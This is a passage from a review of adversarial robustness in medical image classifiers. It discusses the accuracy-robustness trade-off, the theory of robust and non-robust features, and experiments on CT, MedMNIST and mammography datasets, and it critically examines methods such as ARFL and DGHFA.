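*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to showing accuracy and robustness in the same network. The network is a model observer, a program that stands in for a human reader when physicists judge the quality of CT images. Hospitals can use one to find the lowest radiation dose at which faint objects remain visible. The scans showed a plastic block, known as a phantom, containing cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide. The network learned from 30,000 images at eight dose levels to predict where people located a cylinder and how confident they were, on a four-point scale, that one was present.

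The main attack, a form of Carlini–Wagner, searches for the smallest total change that alters the answer. Before adversarial training, it succeeded on 52% of images when aimed at the confidence score and 55% when aimed at the location. Balli and colleagues first tried adding attacked images prepared in advance, which gave no benefit. They then generated new attacks throughout training and weighted the clean and attacked losses equally. The success rate fell to 7%. It was 13% when the training also included attacks on the location, though it is unclear from the paper which task the 13% refers to.

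Training against attacks on the score alone also made the predicted location harder to attack. The two tasks share an encoder, so this supports the claim that adversarial training changes the features and not just the final answer. The network's combined performance at detecting and locating the cylinders in clean images did not change significantly at the dose levels tested.

The 7% warrants caution because this form of Carlini–Wagner has no fixed budget, so a well-tuned search should eventually fool almost any network. A success rate of only 52% on the undefended network suggests that the search often failed for technical reasons, perhaps because Balli and colleagues had to convert a single confidence score into four artificial class scores. The simpler fast gradient attack reached 75%, and a one-step attack that beats an iterative one is a common warning sign. After training, the fast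 gradient attack almost never succeeded at budgets up to about 0.01, but its success rate still peaked near 60% at a budget of around 0.1. The size of the change needed to fool each network would have been more informative than the success rate.

The task is also much simpler than diagnosis. A cylinder in uniform plastic has a known shape and no surrounding anatomy, so the network may need few of the subtle cues that adversarial training tends to suppress. The study shows that a network can become more robust without performing worse on at least one imaging task, but it can't show that the same holds for images of patients.

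### Narrowing the trade-off on natural images

Better training methods reduce the loss of accuracy, at least on everyday pictures. One of the older methods is to make the network deeper. When Xie and Yuille increased their adversarially trained network from 152 to 638 layers, clean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 67.2% and robust accuracy from 42.2% to 46.7%. With ordinary training, extra depth brought little benefit beyond 200 layers. These results seem to conflict with the suggestion by Ma and colleagues that medical networks are fragile because they are already too large, but a network that is too large for ordinary training may still be too small for adversarial training.

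Hou and Liu extend the idea behind dual normalisation from two settings to a continuous range. Their network takes the expected attack budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its features. On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.9% on clean images with the setting for clean images, and 45.2% on images attacked at 8/255 with the setting for strong attacks. Plain adversarial training at that budget reached 84.1% and 43.1%. The setting for clean images gave only 11.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. The setting for strong attacks can be used without knowing whether an image has been attacked, and its clean accuracy was 87.4%. A fair estimate of the improvement over plain adversarial training is therefore about three points of clean accuracy and two of robust accuracy. At this setting, the network is still nearly eight points less accurate than an ordinary one on clean images.

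In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at which training images cause the loss in clean accuracy. They identified images that the network classifies correctly but that an attacker can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual attack budget. Weakening the attacks on these images during training improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness. Their full method also trains the network to match its prediction for a blend of two attacked versions of an image to the same blend of its predictions for the clean versions. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the full method raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding set of standard attacks, from 46.7% to 47.9%.

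They also prove that, in a simplified model where each of two classes forms a Gaussian cloud, robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, but unlabelled examples can close the gap. The number required grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. This is encouraging for hospitals, which often have many more scans than expert labels, but real scans don't form Gaussian clouds, and the experiments used altered copies of labelled images instead of extra unlabelled ones.

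Retraining the whole network may not be necessary. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) measured which weights receive the largest gradients during adversarial training and updated only the top 5% in the main layers. On CIFAR-10, a large pretrained image network reached 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack this way, compared with 41.2% when they updated every weight. The choice of weights matters, because under a weaker attack, updating a random 5% gave only 11.9%, compared with 44.4% for the selected weights. But clean accuracy fell from 96.3% in the original network to 82.6% with the selected weights and 85.0% with full retraining. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy remains.

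## The case that fragile features carry diagnostic information

Critics of adversarial training think much of the lost accuracy is unavoidable. On this view, attacks work because they alter features that predict the diagnosis, so a network that learns to ignore those features has less information. Better methods and more scans could help it use the remaining features well, but they can't restore the information that the training is meant to suppress.

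The two papers behind this argument come from the group that set out the standard form of adversarial training, and Aleksander Madry co-authored both. Neither deals with medical images, but a third paper, from 2026, repeats the main experiment on scans and tissue slides.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supply the definitions. They consider two classes, which in a medical task could be disease (y = +1) and health (y = −1). A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number. This covers the numbers inside a network and also simpler quantities, such as the average brightness of a scan. They rescale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, so that no feature looks important merely because its numbers are large. Then

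useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[ min_{δ ∈ Δ} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the sign of the correct class, and for a useful feature it is positive on average. For a robustly useful feature, the average stays positive even after an attacker chooses, for each image, the change δ in the allowed set Δ that lowers the product most. A useful non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but isn't robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

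Suppose a feature averages 0.3 on diseased images and −0.3 on healthy ones, so its usefulness (its correlation with the diagnosis) is 0.3. If an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.2 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the correlation becomes −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong diagnosis. The same feature can therefore be robust at an attack budget of 1/255 and non-robust at 4/255.

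Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

### Why the most accurate classifier can be the fragile one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simple model where the inputs are themselves the features. One strong feature, x₁, equals the correct label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

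When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the correct sign 51.2% of the time. But most of the noise cancels when a classifier averages all 10,000 weak features. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

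Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the weak features' average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same change moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same.

The most accurate classifier is still open to attack when it uses both kinds of feature. It weights each piece of evidence by the logarithm of its odds. The strong feature gives odds of 19 to 1, or about 2.9 on this scale, while the weak features together typically contribute about 18. The classifier therefore nearly always follows the weak features when the two disagree, and an attacker can reverse the weak features.

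Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error rate of at most e on clean images has a robust accuracy of at most e · p/(1 − p) against this attacker. When p = 0.95, this bound is 19e.

| Classifier (p = 0.95) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Any classifier with 96% clean accuracy | 96% | at most 76% |
| Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy | 99% | at most 19% |
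| Average of 10,000 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The proof relies on the attack giving the weak features of a diseased image exactly the same distribution as those of a healthy one. An attacked diseased image with a correct strong feature therefore looks just like a clean healthy image with a wrong strong feature, and a classifier has to treat the two alike. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean images. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, because that accounts for its entire 1% of errors. Under attack, images with a correct strong feature make up 95% of the total, and the classifier is right on them only where it would have been wrong on the clean images they resemble. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of them correctly, which is 19% of all attacked images.

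The proof assumes that the strong feature is imperfect, because with p = 1 a classifier could use it alone and lose no accuracy. It also assumes that the strong feature's errors are independent of the weak features, and that the attacker can shift every weak feature by at least 2η at once. In a real scan the attacker changes pixels, and each pixel affects many features, so it may not be possible to shift all of them fully in the desired directions. The most important assumption is that the model contains no other robust way to reach the right answer. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume no classifier is both robust and very accurate.

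Ilyas and colleagues describe very similar data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier does exist. Ordinary training still learns a fragile classifier, and only robust training finds the better one. Whether making a network robust must reduce its accuracy therefore depends on the images. Tiny pixel changes don't affect human experts, but that doesn't prove that a network can be robust without losing accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

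### Whether more images would help

The conflict in this model persists even with infinitely many images. In the Gaussian-cloud model from the previous section, by contrast, enough unlabelled images can remove the loss, because a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for the Gaussian clouds.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on different amounts of real data. With few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It acted like extra training data, making the network less sensitive to changes that don't matter. As the number of images grew, the benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered clean accuracy. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6% at a training budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255.

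Han and colleagues saw nearly the opposite across their three kinds of scan, but the task also differed between scans. When they tested chest X-rays alone, training on ten times as many images hardly helped with three conditions. That result is easier to explain if plain adversarial training discards useful features than if it has too few images.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The model shows that useful non-robust features could exist. To find out whether real images contain them, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only those features match the labels. For each training image, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They trained a second network on these pictures and tested it on the original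 test set, which had unaltered images and correct labels.

If the alterations were meaningless noise, the second network should have learned nothing useful. With randomly chosen targets, it reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a harder version, each class had a fixed wrong target, so all dogs might be labelled as cats. The visible features then consistently indicated the wrong class, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

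They also removed non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they changed an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same penultimate-layer features for it as for the training image. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. When they matched the features of an ordinary network instead, the network trained on the resulting pictures had good accuracy on clean images but almost no robustness. The fragility therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training procedure.

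Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the relabelling experiment because an attack may also push robust features slightly towards the target class. With random targets, a new network could learn from that slight push. Goh trained a simple classifier using only provably robust features, and it reached at least 23.5% accuracy on the random version for CIFAR-10; a more complex classifier might do better. On the fixed-target version it scored 6.8%, below chance, so leakage doesn't explain the 43.7%.

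Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations aren't necessary. He trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so the first network's errors had passed on some of what it had learned. Wallace concluded that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

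Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept much of this in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They reply that the second network can only inherit features, and that inherited features must be useful if they work on new test images. This seems right, but the second network still depends on the first. If the first has learned something peculiar to the dataset, the second can learn it too and do well on a test set with the same peculiarity.

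Some attacks don't use predictive features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for such cases, which come from blind spots in one set of weights. Removing a blind spot needn't lower accuracy the way removing a predictive feature may. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to rule out bugs. They claim that networks would still be vulnerable if every bug were fixed.

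Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature useful. Ilyas and colleagues count any feature that correlates with the label as useful, and their tests use networks trained on labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter measure that also requires a feature to stay useful under other training methods.

### The experiment on medical images

Coenraad Mouton and colleagues, most of them at Kiel University, repeated the relabelling experiment in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (released April 2026). They used five MedMNIST datasets: PathMNIST (stained slides of bowel tissue), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (cross-sections of the retina), OrganSMNIST (organs in CT slices) and BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound).

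For each dataset, they first trained an ordinary network on the original images. They kept the training images that it classified correctly and assigned each a random target class. They then used PGD to alter each image over 100 steps, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255, until the network classified it as the target class. They labelled the altered images with their target classes to form a new training set. To a specialist, this set would look like the old one with the diagnoses shuffled. They trained a second network from scratch on the new set and tested it on the unaltered test images with the correct diagnoses.

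The second network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives about 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a network's accuracy on each class, so a network can't score well by favouring the most common diagnosis. The second network also scored well above chance on the other three datasets.

These networks had random targets, so Goh's objection applies, and Mouton and colleagues don't measure how much the robust features leaked. The objection may have less force for the two-class tasks, where the only wrong label is the opposite diagnosis. If the random draw always picked a wrong class, every visible sign of pneumonia in the new training set was labelled "healthy", and leakage can't account for the score of 81.62%. If the draw could also return the original class, leakage might account for part of the score.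 Their remark that robust features no longer correlate with the new labels fits this second possibility better. Repeating the experiment with fixed wrong targets would show whether leakage contributed to the score.

Mouton and colleagues also measured the value of the non-robust features by training networks that mostly ignore them. They used TRADES, which penalises a network when its answer changes under attack, with an attack budget of 4/255. All the networks had the same design, and the researchers searched extensively for good training settings for each one, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the differences.

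| Balanced accuracy | PathMNIST, ordinary | PathMNIST, adversarial training | OctMNIST, ordinary | OctMNIST, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.55% | 76.08% | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Corrupted images | 24.89% | 45.78% | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| AutoAttack at 4/255 | about 0% | 57.45% | about 0% | 59.00% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by about 12 points on PathMNIST and 10 on OctMNIST, with losses of 2 to 12 points across all five datasets. On PneumoniaMNIST, the adversarially trained network scored 83.68% on clean images, only two points more than the network trained on non-robust features alone. Either robust or non-robust features are apparently enough to recognise most cases of pneumonia in these small images, so the two must carry much of the same information.

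The corrupted images come from MedMNIST-C, which alters the test sets with noise, blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and other distortions. On these images, the ordinary OctMNIST network did little better than guessing among the four classes. Adversarial training more than doubled its score and helped on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. The networks trained only on non-robust features mostly fell to just above chance. Non-robust features therefore seem fragile under accidental changes as well as deliberate ones.

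AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every ordinary network to about 0%. For the adversarially trained networks, balanced accuracy fell from 83.68% to 73.85% on PneumoniaMNIST, from 73.71% to 67.88% on OrganSMNIST and from 74.75% to 64.79% on BreastMNIST. The largest fall was on PathMNIST, at nearly 19 points.

### How far the medical result reaches

Mouton and colleagues conclude that a network should keep non-robust features when accuracy on familiar images matters most, and avoid them when shifts are likely and safety is paramount. Their results support this for the five datasets, but several things limit how far it applies to a hospital.

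The images had only 32 × 32 pixels, too few to preserve the fine detail that a radiologist might enlarge an X-ray to see. If some of that detail predicts disease and is easy to disturb, full-size scans would contain more useful fragile features, and hardening would reduce accuracy more. But full-size scans may also contain extra robust information that makes the fragile features unnecessary. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

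All the networks were WRN-16-8, a 16-layer convolutional network. Xie and Yuille found that deeper networks keep more clean accuracy under adversarial training, so part of the 12-point loss may come from using too small a network. Mouton and colleagues also left out pretraining because pretrained weights would bring in features from other images, but many medical networks do start from pretrained weights.

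They also tested only one weight for the TRADES penalty, 5. This weight mattered a lot in Hou and Liu's experiments, so a lower one might have kept most of the resistance to corruption with a smaller loss of accuracy. Doubling the budget to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy slightly further but did not change the overall pattern. Nobody has repeated the comparison at 1/255, which was enough to defeat the networks of Ma and colleagues. Fewer features would count as non-robust at that budget.

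The corruptions are artificial, and the ordinary networks were not trained on them. Mouton and colleagues accept that adding such distortions to the training images could narrow the gap. If it did, a clinic worried only about noise and blur could get much of the benefit without adversarial training.

The loss of clean accuracy reflects more than the removal of fragile features, because adversarial training also smooths the network's response to robust details and is harder to optimise than standard training. The relabelling experiment shows that the fragile features carry information about the label, but not that removing them accounts for the whole loss.

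### Disease signal or dataset artefact

The definition averages over a particular dataset, so a feature counts as useful if it predicts the labels there. It might do so because it reflects the disease, or because it reflects how a laboratory stained, scanned or saved the images. Losing either kind of feature lowers the test score, but only losing a sign of disease harms patients.

PathMNIST is a useful test case because it consists of shrunken images from NCT-CRC-HE, a collection with known faults. Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, reduced each tissue image to three numbers, its average red, green and blue. A simple classifier given only those numbers reached a balanced accuracy of 50.5% across the nine classes. With a full colour histogram, which records how often each shade occurs but not where, it reached 76.2%. The adversarially trained network of Mouton and colleagues scored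 76.1% on small versions of the same test images. The network could have reached that score without recognising cell shapes, although this doesn't prove that it relied on colour.

Average colour is also likely to be a robust feature. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 4/255 can't move the average of any colour by more than that, which is too little to erase a large difference between tissues. An artefact can therefore be robust. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, cite another example, a skin cancer classifier that had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma. A visible ink mark would survive a tiny perturbation. Adversarial training offers no general protection against such artefacts.

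Other faults in the tissue collection are more likely to create non-robust features. Ignatov and Malivenko found that JPEG compression varied with the class. Many images of fat and of empty background had an estimated quality of 30–60%, while debris and normal bowel lining were above 70%. Compression leaves a faint grid of 8 × 8 pixel blocks that a network can easily detect, but small pixel changes might disguise it. On full-size images, the grid could therefore be predictive and fragile but medically meaningless. It probably matters less in Mouton and colleagues' experiment, because shrinking an image from 224 pixels to 32 reduces each block to about one pixel.

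Colour also partly reflects the tissue itself. The standard stain turns cell nuclei purple-blue and the surrounding material pink, so tissues with different cells should differ in colour. Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, tried six methods of evening out the staining on a sample of 13,500 images. A classifier that used only colour scored 82.3% before the correction and between 77.3% and 81.3% afterwards. Fat and background stayed distinct under every method, which Rodrigues and colleagues attribute to real biological differences. Image distortion, by contrast, disproportionately affected one class and was unrelated to the form of the tissue.

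They then trained a small convolutional network on each version. It scored 91.0% on the original images and 89.5% on the black-and-white ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. So a network can lose a very predictive cue with little drop in accuracy, provided other features carry the same information. High accuracy from one group of features, like the 59.24% on PathMNIST, shows that the group is informative, but the diagnosis may not depend on it.

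Testing networks on images from another institution would help to separate disease from artefact, since a stain or file format peculiar to one laboratory should stop predicting the label elsewhere. *STARC-9* (2025) reports that networks trained on the full-size tissue collection scored below 90% on independent images from Stanford, while Ignatov and Malivenko's network reached 97.7% on the collection's own test set. Artefacts may account for some of the lost accuracy, but a change of laboratory can also disturb genuine signs of disease. Mouton and colleagues, who name the lack of independently sourced data as a gap in their study, trained networks on non-robust features alone. Trying those networks on images from another hospital would be a more direct test.

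### Fine detail in mammograms

The best evidence for separating the two kinds of signal comes from breast screening. Makino and colleagues blurred mammograms to remove fine detail and compared the effect on networks and radiologists. Ten radiologists read 720 examinations, each at one of nine levels of blur, including no blur, and five networks read every examination at all nine levels. The researchers analysed microcalcifications separately from soft tissue lesions. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium, which radiologists often have to enlarge the image to see. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger and more diffuse.

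Blurring made it harder for both radiologists and networks to tell malignant microcalcifications from other cases. For soft tissue lesions, it hurt the networks' performance but hardly affected the radiologists'. The networks could have been using a real sign of cancer that people overlook, or the blurred images could have been too different from the ones they were trained on. Makino and colleagues therefore retrained the networks on blurred mammograms. On soft tissue lesions, the retrained networks separated malignant from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. On microcalcifications, some of the loss remained, especially with heavy blurring. The fine detail therefore carried information about microcalcifications that the networks couldn't get from the rest of the image, but they didn't need it for soft tissue lesions.

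Makino and colleagues call the fine detail in soft tissue lesions spurious, which goes further than their evidence. They hypothesise that the networks were relying on the borders of the lesions, which are part of the disease. Borders are an unreliable cue because dense breast tissue often hides them, and the experiment shows that they are dispensable, but they are not artefacts. The result also rests on only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. For microcalcifications, the networks used some detail outside the areas that radiologists had marked as suspicious, and the researchers leave open whether this was spurious or a new sign of disease.

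If adversarial training suppresses much of the fine detail that blurring removes, it should reduce accuracy slightly for masses and more for microcalcifications. When Makino and colleagues pooled the two lesion types, the difference between networks and radiologists disappeared, so a single accuracy figure for breast cancer could hide the loss for microcalcifications. Adversarial training may not suppress the same detail, however, because blurring differs from an adversarial attack and features made of fine detail can be robust.

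## The case for choosing which features the network learns

The min-max objective in adversarial training scores a network only on its diagnoses, not on the features it uses to make them. Some researchers want the training loss to act on the features directly, strengthening those that survive an attack and suppressing the rest. They hope this will reduce accuracy less than retraining on attacked images alone. The result depends on how much the network needs the suppressed features, and the experiments in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* suggest that these features often help with the diagnosis.

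Researchers have tried three methods. One rewards features tied to the correct label. Another penalises the distance between the features of a clean image and those of its attacked copy. A third gives the network extra hand-designed features, such as descriptions of edges and textures, that engineers expect to be stable.

### Rewarding features tied to the label

Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, start from Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful feature, one whose product with the label, y · f(x), is positive on average. They turn this product into an extra term for the training loss:

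L_robust(x) = −(1/HW) Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(|fᵢⱼ(x) · y|)

Here fᵢⱼ is the value at position (i, j) of a feature map with height H and width W, taken from the last convolutional layer. The label y is +1 or −1. The sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) limits the influence of extreme values, and the absolute value is meant to reward features with strong negative correlations as well as strong positive ones. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the products get larger.

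The method, adversarially robust feature learning (ARFL), applies this term to both clean and attacked images:

L = r · [ℓ(x) + λ L_robust(x)] + (1 − r) · [ℓ(x + δ) + λ L_robust(x + δ)]

ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, δ is the change found by PGD, and r is the share of clean images in each batch. Setting r = 1 gives ordinary training and r = 0 gives training on attacked images only. Hao and colleagues mainly use r = 0.5, which they call dual adversarial training, and set the weight λ to 10.

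Applying the term to attacked images makes sense in principle, because a feature that still correlates with the label after an attack is close to what Ilyas and colleagues call robustly useful.

### What the formula rewards

The formula doesn't do this. When y is +1 or −1, |f · y| equals |f|, so the term rewards large activations whatever the diagnosis.

Suppose one feature equals 2 on every mammogram, with or without cancer. It carries no information about the diagnosis, but it scores σ(2) = 0.88 out of a maximum of 1. Another feature equals 0.3 on every image with cancer and −0.3 on every image without. It separates the two groups perfectly but scores only σ(0.3) = 0.57. Averaging y · f over many images before taking the absolute value would have avoided the problem, because y · f for the first feature would average zero in a balanced dataset.

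The sign of the term also differs between two of the preprint's equations. The equation for clean images adds λL_robust, as above, but the combined equation subtracts it for attacked images. Read literally, the equations would make activations larger on clean images and smaller on attacked ones, so the two sets of features would become less alike. The later version, *Safe Breast Cancer Diagnosis Resilient to Mammographic Adversarial Samples* (Hao, Arefan and colleagues, 2025), adds the term in both places, so the minus sign was probably a misprint.

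The later version keeps the absolute value and the same explanation. Hao and colleagues have released their code, which may compute something different from the printed formula. As published, though, the term doesn't select features tied to the label. The network can still learn to diagnose cancer because the classification loss depends on the label, but any benefit from the extra term must have another cause.

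One possible cause is a change of scale. Larger activations can make the class scores so extreme that the gradient used by PGD rounds to zero. The attack then stalls even though the features are no harder to move. Hao and colleagues don't report any test that would reveal this, such as an attack that works without gradients.

### Results on 9,548 mammograms

Hao and colleagues used two collections of mammograms with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The first has 4,346 images from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), 366 of whom had cancer. The second, the public Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD), has 5,202 images from 1,775 patients, 1,310 of whom had cancer. The collections came from different makes of scanner.

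The researchers used VGG16, an older 16-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. They compared ARFL with TRADES, domain-specific batch normalisation (DSBN) and multi-instance robust self-training (MIRST). DSBN uses separate normalisation settings, as Han and colleagues' dual-norm network does. MIRST, which other researchers developed for breast ultrasound, trains on image copies attacked at several strengths. The table gives the average AUC over five splits of the data.

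| Training method | UPMC, clean | UPMC, attacked | CMMD, clean | CMMD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Ordinary + ARFL | 0.700 | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Attacked images only | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.437 |
| Attacked images only + ARFL | 0.625 | 0.592 | 0.486 | 0.457 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| Half clean, half attacked + ARFL | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.673 |
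| DSBN | 0.541 | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.555 |
| TRADES | 0.637 | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| MIRST | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.648 |

Mixed training with ARFL gave the highest AUC on attacked images in both collections, and it matched or beat ordinary training on clean images. If this result held up, it would be good evidence that a network can gain robustness without losing accuracy.

On CMMD, however, almost all of the improvement comes from mixing clean and attacked images. Mixing alone raised the AUC on attacked images from 0.415 to 0.663, and ARFL added only 0.010, much less than the standard deviation between splits (0.033). ARFL seems to matter more on UPMC, where it added 0.082 under attack, but the attacked AUC without ARFL varied widely between splits there (standard deviation 0.094). The only significance test that Hao and colleagues report compares mixed training with training on attacked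 images only, both with ARFL, so it tests the benefit of mixing but not that of ARFL.

Tuning may also have favoured ARFL on UPMC. Hao and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 100 on that collection and found the highest test AUC at 10, the value they used in the main experiments. Choosing λ on separate images would be fairer.

The UPMC results also changed over time. Carey's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* reports the figures the researchers presented at a radiology conference in 2023. ARFL then had an AUC of 0.683 on clean images and 0.637 on attacked ones, barely ahead of MIRST's 0.636 under attack. In the 2024 preprint, ARFL's AUCs were higher, at 0.693 and 0.678, while the figures for the comparison methods were the same. The researchers don't explain the change.

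Some of the comparison methods also did surprisingly badly. DSBN was close to guessing even on clean images, although Han and colleagues' dual-norm networks did nearly as well as ordinary ones. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing between the two sets of normalisation settings at test time. Training only on attacked images gave a clean AUC of 0.455 on CMMD, which is worse than guessing. Hao and colleagues suggest that their datasets are too small for adversarial training to work well. They also write that this training improved results under attack on UPMC, but in their table the AUC falls from 0.588 to 0.569.

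A further experiment used "two moons", an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. Adding ARFL to mixed training raised accuracy from 95.8% to 96.0% on clean points and from 72.6% to 79.6% on attacked ones. Training on attacked points alone reached 81.8% under attack, but only 84.4% on clean points. ARFL therefore gave the best compromise between clean and attacked accuracy.

### A test attack one hundredth the size

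The attacks on mammograms had a budget of 0.01 during training but only 0.0001 during testing. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the test attack could change each pixel by at most about a fortieth of one step in an ordinary 256-level image, and saving the image in that format would round the change away. Hao and colleagues say they chose a small budget to keep the attack invisible, but a change of one full step is also invisible.

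Even so, this tiny attack lowered the ordinary network's AUC on CMMD from 0.649 to 0.415, which shows how fragile its features were. Resisting the attack is an improvement, but a very limited one. Hao and colleagues don't report whether their network can resist attacks of 0.01, the size it was trained on, or of 1/255, which defeated Ma and colleagues' networks. They varied the training budget from 0.005 to 0.1 and found that the AUC levelled off at about 0.01, but they don't report doing the same for the test budget. The ranking of the methods could also change under a stronger attack. The AUC of TRADES on UPMC, for example, fell by only 0.005 under the weak one.

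Another reason to expect trouble at larger budgets is that Hao and colleagues retrained only the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers after it. The twelve earlier convolutional layers kept the filters they had learned from ordinary ImageNet training. Xie and Yuille couldn't make ordinarily trained filters robust by refitting the normalisation layers alone. Hao and colleagues changed more of the network, but left most of the features an attacker would exploit in place.

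### Aligning the features of clean and attacked images

Alignment penalises features for changing under attack, whether or not they predict the diagnosis, and relies on the rest of the loss to keep them useful. *DGHFA* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) uses alignment in distillation, where a small "student" network learns from a large "teacher". The teachers are vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, and one specialises in tissue slides and the other in chest X-rays. The student is a ResNet-18, and the aim is to make it robust even though the teacher is not.

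Many earlier methods align a clean image only with its most strongly attacked version. Xiao and colleagues save several versions of the image along the path of a PGD attack, from weakly to strongly altered, and penalise the distance between the features of each version and those of the clean image:

L_align = Σₛ wₛ ‖E(x) − E(x̃ₛ)‖²

E is the student's encoder, x is the clean image, and x̃ₛ is the version attacked at strength s. The weights change during training:

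wₛ = exp(β · s · t/T) / Σₛ′ exp(β · s′ · t/T)

where t is the current round of training, T is the total number of rounds, and β is 2. With three strengths numbered 1, 2 and 3, the weights start out equal and end at about 2%, 12% and 87%. Xiao and colleagues write that mild attacks get larger weights at first, but under this formula they never do. Training still moves gradually towards the strong attacks, which is meant to let the student learn stable features before it faces the hardest cases. More intermediate versions generally helped, up to about six.

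A penalty on distance also has a loophole. Dividing every feature by ten cuts the squared distance by a factor of a hundred, and later layers can often undo the change by multiplying by ten. ARFL's term has the opposite weakness, since larger features are enough to satisfy it. A better score on either term therefore doesn't prove that the diagnosis is harder for an attack to change. Measuring movement relative to the normal spread of each feature would close the loophole.

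The other half of the method trains the student to match the teacher's gradients. The reasoning is that a well-trained teacher's gradients emphasise edges, textures and other diagnostic cues, so a student with similar gradients should rely on the same cues. The loss gives more weight to images on which the teacher's predictions are uncertain and to disease classes that are easy to attack.

The printed equations for this half have problems too. One subtracts the gradients for the student's weights from those for the teacher's, which isn't possible when the two networks have different numbers of weights. Xiao and colleagues may have used gradients with respect to the image, which would be the same size for both networks. Another equation lowers the weight of a class whose risk is above average, although according to the text vulnerable classes get more weight. A conference reviewer asked for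 a clearer explanation of that equation.

### Gains of 2.3 and 1.7 points

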